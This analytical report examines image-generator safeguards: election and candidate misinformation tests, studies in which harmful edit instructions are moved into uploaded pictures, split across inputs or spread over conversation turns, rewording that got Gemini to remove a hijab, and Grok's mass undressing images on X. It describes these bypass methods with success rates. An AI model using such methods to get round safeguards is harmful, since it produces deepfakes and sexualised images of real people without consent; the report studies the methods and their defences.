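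When the Brennan Center published its study, it contacted all the major AI companies. Norden said in August that the companies that had responded were willing to talk. OpenAI's changes by October suggest that these failures can be fixed, but the published results don't show whether the study prompted those changes.

### False claims about midterm candidates

In late October, less than a week after the Brennan Center praised OpenAI's progress, NewsGuard published a test of OpenAI's new image generator. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims, reported in *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) that the generator produced images supporting false claims about midterm election candidates in 80% of cases.

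The precision of this figure depends on the number of prompts. In an earlier comparison, NewsGuard gave three generators 20 prompts from its database of provably false claims. Grok made images that could support the claims in 16 cases, Midjourney in nine and OpenAI's DALL-E in two. If 16 of 20 prompts succeed, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. If the October test was the same size, its result is just as imprecise, but even 56% is far above DALL-E's earlier 10%. The two OpenAI results are only roughly comparable because the earlier prompts concerned major news stories.

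The Brennan Center and NewsGuard can both be right, because they asked for different things. The Brennan Center's reported examples are mainly scenes and documents about how elections work, while NewsGuard asked for pictures of candidates. OpenAI may have tightened its safeguards for election fraud but not those for candidates. It also released new image models quickly that autumn, so the two groups may have tested different versions.

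Since 2024, ChatGPT's weakness has shifted from pictures about voting to pictures of candidates. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's first test, it produced no misleading pictures of candidates but did produce misleading pictures for 11 of the 20 voting prompts. By October 2026, it was turning fraud scenes into cartoons, while OpenAI's new generator produced most of the candidate pictures that NewsGuard requested.

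A policy change in 2025 probably explains much of this. When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o, it began to allow pictures of public figures, who can opt out by filling in a form. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) describes a test of the new rules in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked six image and video generators to show 15 public figures at a protest. ChatGPT allowed about half of them, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York. Grok allowed all 15, and Meta AI declined only Taylor Swift. Gemini had been among the strictest but had just begun to allow realistic pictures of people such as Biden and Trump.

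OpenAI's Sora, an app for making videos, was far stricter than ChatGPT. OpenAI attributed the difference to the greater risk of deception from realistic video and sound. The company could evidently block most depictions of public figures, so ChatGPT's permissiveness was largely a choice.

The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence that users can get round OpenAI's filters. In the Images 2.5 test, OpenAI's own grader passed many political pictures as harmless that NewsGuard might have counted as failures. Some of the pictures NewsGuard obtained may still break OpenAI's rule against convincing deepfakes, but a request that succeeds the first time was never blocked, so it doesn't show a blocked user finding another way.

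NewsGuard has since found a similar weakness with documents. *Le nouveau générateur d'images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that ChatGPT's new generator readily made fake front pages of real newspapers carrying false claims about European leaders. A name filter works poorly against these fakes because they deceive by showing a page the newspaper never printed, and genuine front pages are full of politicians' names too.

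### Satire and news illustration

Banning political figures and voting scenes altogether would be the obvious response to these failures, but it would also block legitimate uses. Stability AI came close to banning candidates just before the 2024 election, when it blocked 96% of requests about people on the presidential tickets. Those prompts came from news headlines, and many described rallies or speeches, so the blocking would have hindered newsrooms illustrating articles nearly as much as propagandists.

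Satirists would also lose out. Fortune (2024) reported that many AI images in the 2024 campaign were too absurd to fool anyone, such as one of Trump riding a cat while holding a rifle. Politicians also use AI to depict themselves and each other. CJR describes a campaign advertisement in which Andrew Cuomo, then running for mayor of New York, drives a subway train and washes skyscraper windows. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted AI parodies of his opponents a year after signing a law against deceptive election deepfakes.

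Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, defended the looser rules by arguing that employees of AI companies should not decide what other people may create. Her argument is strongest for jokes that no reasonable person would believe, and weaker for a realistic picture of a named candidate being arrested, which harms the candidate just as much if its creator meant it as a joke.

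Satire can also lose its label as it spreads. The Center for Countering Digital Hate traced an AI image of Trump at a cookout to an X account that identified itself as a parody only in its profile. Other accounts reposted the picture without a fact-check, and one of those posts reached 369,500 views. No prompt filter could have predicted that the image would spread this way, because the original request may have been an innocent joke.

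ChatGPT's switch to cartoons is a promising compromise for such cases. A cartoon of someone stuffing a ballot box can illustrate an article or mock a politician, but it can't pass for a security camera recording. The switch does hinder people with a good reason to want realism, such as an election office preparing a lesson on how to spot a tampered drop box, but they are probably few and could stage the photograph themselves.

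## Tests and incidents involving uploaded images and conversations

When the Brennan Center's researchers gave Gemini a picture from Runway, the harmful request was split between the picture and the typed instruction. Many image generators now accept pictures and use earlier messages, so a text filter may check only part of a request. If companies guard typed text better than these other inputs, users could move harmful requests into a picture or an earlier message.

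### How a picture or an earlier message carries an instruction

A text filter checks strings of characters, but an uploaded photograph reaches the system as pixels, so the filter can't check any writing in it. The image model can often interpret that writing. For example, if someone circles a lamp in a photograph of a bedroom, writes "remove" next to it and uploads it without a message, a capable model will delete the lamp. Developers want this to work because pointing at part of a picture is easier than describing it.

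Conversations cause a similar problem. "Make it larger and put it on the wall" may be harmless or harmful, depending on what "it" is. The generator needs the earlier messages, or a summary of them, to draw the right thing. A filter that checks each message separately doesn't have that context.

A company can have a multimodal model check all the inputs together, as OpenAI says it does for Images 2.0. The checker then has to interpret the combination as accurately as the generator does, or the filter-generator discrepancy will occur with images as well as text.

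### Refusals mostly follow the wording

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, tested how products weigh a picture and an editing instruction when neither is disguised. They combined each of 330 safe and 330 unsafe pictures, from 11 categories of risk, with the same nine instructions. Three instructions were neutral, such as improving the quality; three asked the product to obscure sensitive content; and three asked for something harmful. They sent all 5,940 combinations to small or older models from Google and OpenAI, and to Alibaba's Qwen editor.

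Google's model refused 87.1% of the harmful instructions and OpenAI's refused 81.6%, with almost no difference between safe and unsafe pictures. When the instruction was neutral but the picture was unsafe, they refused only 24.2% and 22.4%. The unsafe picture explains only some of these refusals, because the models also refused 10.6% and 6.8% of neutral edits to safe pictures.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether the models should have refused more of the neutral edits. Brightening a violent photograph adds little harm, since the user already has the photograph. Both models more clearly erred in refusing about a fifth of the requests to obscure something in an unsafe picture. OpenAI's model also seemed to react to particular words. It always refused one harmful instruction, which contained the word "inappropriate", but allowed another a third of the time, although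 OpenAI's moderation service gave both the same score.

Sexual content was the main exception. Google's model allowed 65.2% of edits to safe pictures in that category but only 24.4% of edits to unsafe ones, probably because nudity classifiers are well developed. The models treated political pictures much less consistently. OpenAI's model allowed 70.4% of edits to unsafe ones, and Google's allowed 34.8%.

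Qwen's online service blocked about 2% of harmful instructions on safe pictures and 12% on unsafe ones, and the figures for neutral instructions were almost the same. Yang and colleagues attribute this to basic text filtering, but an image filter seems more likely, because the block rate varied with the picture and hardly at all with the instruction.

### The same request as text and as a picture

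Two studies tested the effect of moving a harmful instruction from the text to the picture. In the first, *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (2026), Hou, Sun and colleagues put the instruction inside the uploaded picture and left the text empty. They made 1,054 such pictures in 15 categories, including forged documents, tampered evidence and removed watermarks, and sent them to four commercial products and three open models.

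The study's best-known result is a success rate of 80.9% on Google's Nano Banana Pro, which is the share of requests the product did not refuse, whether or not the edit worked. Gemini 3 Pro, used as the judge, rated 70.6% of requests as leading to an edit that both worked and was seriously harmful. For GPT Image 1.5, the two figures were 70.3% and 52.0%. Seedream 4.5 accepted 94.1% of requests, and the online version of Qwen-Image-Edit accepted 97.5%. The judge's ratings seem reasonable on average, since in a sample of the edited pictures it rated 75.0% as seriously harmful and people rated 75.1% that way.

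Few of the other tests cover deceptive images. In this one, Nano Banana Pro accepted every request to tamper with evidence and GPT Image 1.5 accepted 92.3%. These requests produced a seriously harmful edit 92.3% of the time on Nano Banana Pro, but only 48.7% of the time on GPT Image 1.5.

Hou and colleagues tested whether moving the instruction into the picture helped, which these figures don't show. They wrote out the instructions for a fifth of their cases (205, judging from the percentages) as ordinary text and compared the results.

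Ye, Fan and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison in *When the Editing Intent Is Split*, using newer products and 766 cases, some adapted from the first study. They also tested a third version, which splits the request between the text and a picture so that neither is harmful alone. They used Gemma 4, an open model from Google, to judge the results. Of 350 edited pictures, it rated 76.0% as valid, high-risk edits, and people rated 75.4% that way.

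The table compares the text and picture versions. A harmful edit is one that worked and that the judge rated as high-risk.

| Product | Test | Accepted as text | Accepted as picture | Harmful edit from text | Harmful edit from picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | Hou and colleagues | 46.8% | 71.7% | 42.0% | 54.1% |
| Nano Banana Pro | Hou and colleagues | 48.8% | 84.4% | 44.9% | 71.2% |
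| Qwen-Image-Edit | Hou and colleagues | 88.8% | 96.1% | 72.2% | 71.7% |
| Seedream 4.5 | Hou and colleagues | 93.2% | 93.7% | 86.3% | 84.9% |
| GPT Image 2 | Ye, Fan and colleagues | 18.0% | 59.5% | 16.0% | 55.1% |
| Nano Banana Pro | Ye, Fan and colleagues | 40.4% | 65.9% | 37.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro | Ye, Fan and colleagues | 48.2% | 74.6% | 43.2% | 61.4% |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | Ye, Fan and colleagues | 55.5% | 80.6% | 50.2% | 73.6% |

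This is the best evidence that a harmful request blocked by a text safeguard can get through in another form. GPT Image 2 accepted 138 of the 766 requests as text and 456 as pictures. At least 318 of the 628 requests it refused as text (51%) must therefore have got through as pictures. The share could be as high as 73% if all the pictures that got through were versions of requests it had refused as text. For the other three products in the newer study, the minimum share ranges from 43% to 57%.

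If everyone whose typed request GPT Image 2 refused put the same request into a picture, between half and three quarters of those requests would get past the safeguards. But at least 27% of the refused requests also failed as pictures, so checking the text would prevent some harm even if every refused user knew this method and tried it once.

Splitting the request across both inputs raised acceptance further, to 68.3% for GPT Image 2 and 76.1% for Nano Banana Pro. On the Qwen and Seedream products, acceptance was 17 and 12 points higher than with the picture version, but harmful edits rose by less than one point. These products apparently accepted many requests without identifying what the user wanted.

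The newer study's results call for some caution. Most of its percentages for the text and picture versions do not correspond to whole numbers out of 766, although those for GPT Image 2's acceptance do. They may be averages over several runs, or there may be mistakes. The researchers also chose cases that suited the split version. GPT Image 2 accepted between 2.1% and 100% of split requests depending on the category of harm, a range that its average hides. The text versions stated the harmful request plainly, so the comparison doesn't show that a picture works better than careful rewording.

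### New inputs and guarded text

The problem shown in the table began with product features rather than text filters. Developers made image models that follow marks and writing in pictures because customers find them useful, and such a model can follow a harmful mark whether or not anyone filters the text. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) describes a large number of sexualised images from Grok that also followed a new feature, one-click editing.

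Image input lets people hide harmful requests in pictures, and they have a reason to do so when a model's safeguards are weaker for images than for text. GPT Image 2 refused 82.0% of harmful requests as plain text, and hiding them in pictures more than tripled the number of harmful edits. Seedream 4.5 already accepted 93.2% of the requests as text, so hiding them offered almost no advantage and slightly reduced the number of harmful edits.

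Improving the checks on pictures would be a better way to close that gap than removing the text safeguards, which would let the plain requests through as well. Testers also need to include pictures, because an audit that uses only typed prompts, like the one by Kharlapenko and colleagues, cannot find these failures.

### Defences that take the picture into account

The simplest defence is to extract any writing from the picture and run it through a text filter. Ye, Fan and colleagues found that this stopped 78.2% of requests when the picture contained a written instruction, but only 4.1% of the split requests, whose pictures convey the harmful part without words.

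Hou and colleagues propose that, before editing a picture, an image model should use its own language component to consider whether the result would be safe. On a local copy of Qwen-Image-Edit, this cut acceptance from 100% to 66.9% and harmful edits from 90.3% to 61.7%. The paper describes the result as comparable with leading commercial products, which is fair for acceptance but not for harmful edits, which GPT Image 1.5 produced in only 52.0% of cases. The defence also works less well on fabricated or misleading content, because recognising it takes more knowledge of the world than a small model has.

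In the newer study, the defence works out the complete edit from all the inputs before judging it. With this defence, a later Qwen editor's acceptance of split requests fell from 100% to 6.9%, and harmful edits fell from 54.3% to 2.4%. But the defence also accepted only 11 of 100 harmless edits presented in the same split form.

With a more relaxed rule, it accepted 60 of the 100 harmless edits but stopped only 66.8% of the harmful ones. A product that refused 40% of legitimate edits would still frustrate users. But few ordinary requests take this unusual form, so most customers would probably have a smaller share refused.

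### Requests spread over a conversation

Earlier research spread a request over several messages that each look harmless. *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Editing Step by Step* (2024) did this with a series of edits to one picture. The researchers took 50 requests that had failed when split into two edits and split them into three, four or five instead. The success rate rose with the number of edits.

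The paper's explanation is that smaller steps hide the intention better. That is plausible, but all 50 requests had already failed, and some would probably have succeeded on another try without more steps. A fair comparison would give the original two-step versions the same number of extra attempts.

*When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025) describes an attack that splits a harmful request across messages and relies on the system's memory to put it back together. The researchers tested it on a system they built with three kinds of memory used in industry and seven safety filters. The attack worked even with filters on both the input and the output, and it also got past the safeguards of DALL·E 3 and Google's Imagen.

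In both studies the conversation ends with a single prohibited picture, which a good enough output check could still catch. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) describes a harder case, in which the user asks for a series of pictures, like the panels of a comic strip, and the hateful meaning emerges only from the series. A prompt filter and an output check could both correctly pass every panel. Only a check on the whole story could find the problem, and the user may assemble the panels somewhere else.

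### ChatGPT and the Mindgard prompt

In June 2026, the BBC reported that researchers at Mindgard, a British AI security company, had got ChatGPT to produce sexual and violent images by slightly altering a popular prompt for making funny pictures. According to The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026), the images included sexual violence and gruesome crime scenes.

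The prompt never explicitly asked for any of this, so its text contained no harmful instruction for a filter to find. This makes it more like the innocent-looking prompts from the Adversarial Nibbler competition than a disguised request. A filter could recognise the prompt only after someone had seen what it led to.

OpenAI responded that it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) reports that the researchers then said small changes could still get disturbing images out of ChatGPT. When a company blocks one way round its safeguards, a close variant often works soon afterwards.

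The patch may still have helped, but the reports don't give success rates for the original prompt before the patch or for the variants afterwards. If the original worked half the time and the variants work once in a hundred attempts, the patch was a large improvement. The prompt was also part of an online trend, and people who copy a prompt from social media are less likely to find a working variant than a company that does this professionally. Mindgard has a commercial interest in showing that safeguards fail, although the BBC reviewed examples of the images.

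A follow-up a month later shows that such cases are hard to interpret. Mindgard told Axios that the same prompt also worked on Grok and supplied a video demonstration. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed.

Both accounts can be true. If the prompt works one time in ten, five attempts will all fail 59% of the time, so a journalist who stops after five and a researcher who keeps going could reach opposite conclusions.

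### Removing a hijab from a picture

The Guardian's test of October 2026 used an uploaded picture, but the outcome still depended on how the request was worded. A far-right member of the French parliament had posted a picture of a real Muslim woman, altered to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress. The newspaper then asked several chatbots to remove the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman. ChatGPT and Grok did so at once (Young, 2026, *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests*). Gemini responded that it could not alter someone's appearance without their consent, but when the newspaper asked it to make the woman look more "western", it produced a picture of her without the hijab.

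Only Gemini's result shows a user getting round a refusal. ChatGPT and Grok complied with the initial request, although both declined to remove a dress. Their rules seem to cover nudity but not the removal of religious clothing. Eviane Leidig of the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a US think tank, told the newspaper that removing a hijab may not clearly break platform rules but is still harmful.

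The Gemini case involved ordinary rewording. The second request didn't mention the hijab, and its effect was clear only when the request was considered together with the picture. An output check that compared the woman before and after the edit could have detected that her hijab was gone, however the request was worded.

A single refusal followed by a single success could also be chance, since image generators sometimes accept a prompt they have just refused. A second example makes this less likely. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) reports that Gemini also refused to remove a Sikh man's turban and then did so after the same change of wording. It removed a Catholic nun's habit, despite the reasons it had given for not removing the hijab. Measuring how much the wording matters would require sending both versions many times with many pictures, but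 one counterexample is enough to show that the refusal was not reliable.

In *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a letter to the newspaper Dawn, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes uploading photographs of women in hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot tools. Twenty-two replaced the hijab with invented hair, and the other three gave inconsistent results. A letter is a weak source, and this one concerns a bias in the tools rather than an attempt to defeat a safeguard. If the researcher asked only for a professional portrait, as people usually do with headshot tools, the prompt contained nothing for a filter to block.

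## Evidence on whether users move to other tools

Attack studies show that people can bypass safeguards, but not how many do. Measuring that would require tracking users after a refusal and counting the harmful images they go on to make, including with other companies' tools. No company appears to have published such data. The closest thing to a natural experiment came in January 2026, when X restricted image editing by Grok.

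### Grok on X before and after the restrictions

In December 2025, xAI began letting people on X ask Grok to edit pictures in public posts. Use rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who owns both companies, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many, according to The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimates that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. The Decoder reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, using a sample of 20,000, put the share of sexualised images of men, women or children at 65%.

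X responded on 8 January by limiting Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, while the standalone Grok app stayed free, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers. It also blocked users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026).

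The best before-and-after figures come from *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) by AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris. In a sample of 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January, about half showed people in minimal clothing. On 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%.

That large fall is hard to attribute to a prompt filter. The paywall had already cut off most users, and the second sample ended on the day X announced the editing ban. X may have tightened its filters earlier without announcing it. The craze may also have been fading, or the public outcry may have discouraged people.

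Some users continued to ask Grok for sexualised images of real people. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March. In 50,041 of them, Grok had made an image that the researchers could still retrieve. A multimodal model flagged 2,643 of these conversations as containing sexualised images of real people made on request, and a human annotator confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. Excluding 57 cases in which users claimed to be the person in the picture lowers the figure to 2.94%.

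The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted any sexualised image, while Fontana and colleagues counted only those where the user had explicitly asked to sexualise a real person, so the two figures don't show that sexualised images fell from 65% to 3%. Fontana and colleagues also have no comparable sample from before the restrictions. Their figure leaves out requests that Grok refused, so it doesn't show how well the safeguards worked.

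The types of request suggest where the safeguards were weak. Only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved changing someone's clothes to swimwear, which X had named in its ban, while 54.1% involved a sexualised outfit. Without an earlier breakdown, we can't tell whether users switched from bikinis to costumes when Grok began to refuse bikinis, or whether costumes were already just as popular.

### The standalone app and other wording

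Despite the restrictions on X, users could still turn to Grok's website and app, which the same company runs. AI Forensics found that these could produce far more explicit images than Grok on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews that an overwhelming majority of the user-made Grok content in a mid-January analysis showed nudity or sexual activity.

This doesn't show that people moved there from X. The app had offered a "spicy mode" for adult content since the summer of 2025, so many of its users may have been making such images all along. Making adult images of invented people is also different from undressing a real person in an image.

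Reuters tested requests about real people more directly in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). After X announced its curbs, nine reporters asked the Grok chatbot to alter photographs, often warning it that the person pictured had not consented. According to the security company Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 five days later, while products from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts. The drop in Grok's rate could be due to chance. Someone refused by ChatGPT could therefore have got the picture from Grok, but the test didn't measure how many people did this.

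In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of famous women, including an elected US politician, on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that guides to getting round Grok's restrictions were circulating publicly. According to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), users had also learned to replace direct requests with veiled descriptions, and Canada's privacy commissioner saw no evidence yet that the new restrictions were effective. A few dozen examples show that people could still get round the restrictions, but we can't tell from them how many people did.

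### Running a model without the company

A company's prompt filter works because every prompt has to pass through the company's computers. Someone who downloads an openly released model can run it without the prompt filter or an output check, because both are separate programs that the generator doesn't need. The developer never sees the prompts and can't update the rules or suspend an account. The effects of safety training remain in the downloaded files, but users can undo them with further training.

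The models that users could switch to vary widely in how much protection they offer. Han and colleagues attacked more than 200 models from Hugging Face, a website that hosts openly released AI models, and found that many remained somewhat safe even without added safeguards. The risk was greatest in a smaller group, which included models openly intended for sexual content and others that looked harmless until they were tested. The researchers reported the high-risk cases to Hugging Face. These results are mildly reassuring about someone who picks a model at random, but less so about people who want forbidden images, because they will look for a model that makes them.

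Users don't need a powerful computer or technical skill to switch tools, because Hugging Face hosts "Spaces", small web tools that run a model in the browser, often for free. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin of AI Forensics, 2026) used a language model to review the code of the most popular image and video Spaces. About 3% checked the output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. The researchers then tested the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces with one plainly worded request to undress an AI-generated person, and seven complied.

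### Demand for undressing tools

Bouchaud and Semenzin also collected some of the only public data on what people ask such tools to do. They put their own image-editing Spaces online for a week, without advertising them as sexual, and recorded the prompts. The Spaces always returned an error message instead of an image. Of 1,081 different submissions, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those (about 650) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture. Recognisable public figures appeared in only 3.6% of requests, and 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor.

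The researchers call the 73% a lower bound for Spaces of this kind, because their own Space didn't advertise sexual uses. The figure could also be too high, because people who got the error message may have reworded their requests and tried again, and each version counted as another submission. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded nothing that would identify users, so they can't say how many people sent the requests or whether another product had refused them first.

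Undressing apps are also easy to find. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros (2026) found links to 54 commercial apps on Reddit, where less skilled users tend to gather. On 4chan, more technical users shared 156 add-ons for image models, made to depict 141 female celebrities. Experts also taught newcomers, so someone whose prompt is refused may only need to find the right forum.

The supply of specialised models is much larger. On eight sharing sites, *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found 23,947 models advertised by their makers for uses the sites prohibit or restrict. The models averaged about 8,800 downloads, and the most popular had more than 19 million. These totals overstate the supply of undressing tools because the study counted versions and copies separately and more than a third of the models infringed intellectual property. Only 935 imitated real people.

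*Monet* also reports that a major sharing site announced stricter content requirements on 23 April 2025. The next day, a huge number of its models appeared on an archive with no published content policy. Overall, 11.99% of the harmful models remained available after their original host sites banned them.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the new rules may have influenced developers' choice of platform. But every harmful model on the archive was a copy from another site, and so many were copied in one day that it seems more likely archivists were preserving them than that developers made thousands of separate decisions to leave. Developers also kept publishing new harmful models on the original site at almost the same rate, 451 in April and 446 in May. The files survived the ban, but how many users followed them is unknown.

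Sharing sites can reject a model before anyone downloads it, which a prompt filter can't do. Researchers at MIT and Thorn, a child safety nonprofit, examined how add-ons change a model's internal calculations, without generating any images. According to WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, their method recognised every add-on in the test that had been adapted to produce child sexual abuse material. Rejecting a model doesn't remove copies that people already have.

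### Forums after a deepfake site closed

The most direct attempt to measure displacement looked at the effects of a law and a website's closure, not of a prompt filter. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later, one of the largest sites for deepfake pornography shut down. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined what happened on three other forums.

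For each section devoted to AI or fake images, they estimated expected activity from a mix of the forum's other pornographic sections, weighted to match the section's activity before the two events. The table shows the average difference between actual and expected activity over the following 23 weeks. A newly active contributor is one who had not posted in the previous two months.

| Forum section | Extra posts per week | Extra newly active contributors per week |
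|---|---|---|
| Site A, fakes and AI | +737 | +111 |
| Site B, AI-generated | +103 | +11 |
| Site B, fakes | +17 (not significant) | Not estimated |
| Site B, celebrities | −65 (not significant) | Not estimated |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | Not available |

Of 1,000 sampled opening posts from the 4chan section, 86.1% asked for fake sexual images of someone, usually a private individual. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity to other sites.

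The total number of posts on these forums certainly didn't fall, but the increase seems too large for displacement to explain. The closed site had 48,734 posts in its seven years, or about 134 a week. Even if all that activity had moved to Site A, it would account for less than a fifth of the increase there, unless the closed site had become far busier towards the end. The rise on Site A also began in March, before either event. Better and cheaper AI tools probably explain much of the growth, since they would increase posts in the AI sections without affecting the ordinary pornography used for comparison.

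### Determined and casual users

All this fits the view that prompt filters do little to stop determined users. Free tools without filters are easy to find, and forum members help each other use them, so someone set on making a fake nude image of a particular classmate will probably succeed whatever OpenAI's filter does.

But the surge on X suggests that many people are not so determined. Undressing apps and specialised models existed well before December 2025. If everyone who wanted such pictures had already been using them, a new button on X would hardly have led to millions of sexualised images in nine days. Much of the demand evidently depended on the tool being free, visible and part of a shared joke. People who joined in for those reasons had little reason to look for a replacement when X removed the tool.

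Fontana and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of how many cases a filter might push to other tools rather than prevent. Their 1,526 cases came from 839 users. Of these users, 170 appeared more than once and accounted for 857 cases, and nine accounted for 309. If a perfect filter had stopped every case, all 170 repeat users had made the same number of images elsewhere, and the other 669 users had given up, then 857 of the 1,526 cases, or 56%, would have moved to other tools.

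The real share could be higher or lower. The researchers saw only a sample of conversations, so some users who appeared once may have made many more requests. X had also limited the tool to subscribers before the count began, which presumably removed many casual users. Among the people who joined in over New Year, the share willing to seek out another tool was probably smaller.

Moving to another tool can also reduce the harm even if users make just as many images. On X, Grok posted the result as a public reply, often where the victim and her followers could see it. With a separate app, the user has to upload the victim's photograph and then choose to publish the result. Some users will do both, but each extra step gives people a chance to stop.

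Users should be least likely to move to other tools when a safeguard prevents accidental harm. Someone who asks for something innocent and gets a gruesome picture didn't want it, so they have no reason to look for one elsewhere.

### Data that would settle the matter

xAI could answer part of the question from its own records. It would need to take the accounts that asked Grok to undress people on X before 8 January and count their requests, refusals and finished images on X, the website and the app in the following weeks. Separate figures for subscribers would help to distinguish the effect of the paywall from that of the filters.

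A planned experiment would give better evidence. A company introducing a stricter filter could first apply it to a random selection of accounts, then compare the number of harmful images per account with that of everyone else. The count would have to include images made with reworded prompts, other languages, uploads and the company's other products, and the same judge would have to assess them all. The experiment should also track harmless requests, to measure how much the stricter filter interferes with them.

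The company could still tell from its records only that some people had stopped, not whether they had gone elsewhere. To find out, researchers would need volunteers who agree to share data on their use of several apps, but people who make abusive images are unlikely to volunteer. Companies could also compare digital fingerprints of photographs from refused requests to see whether the same picture appears at another service. Neither method would detect someone running a model at home.

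Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children rose from 67,000 in 2024 to over 1.5 million in 2025, according to WebWire. These totals don't show which tools people used or whether another tool had refused them, so they can't be used to tell whether users moved from one tool to another.

Outsiders have had little success in getting company data. In late 2025, Fontana and colleagues asked X for access under the European Union's Digital Services Act, and X declined. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that two attorneys general are suing several of Musk's companies over Grok's sexualised images, and these cases could make some of the records public.
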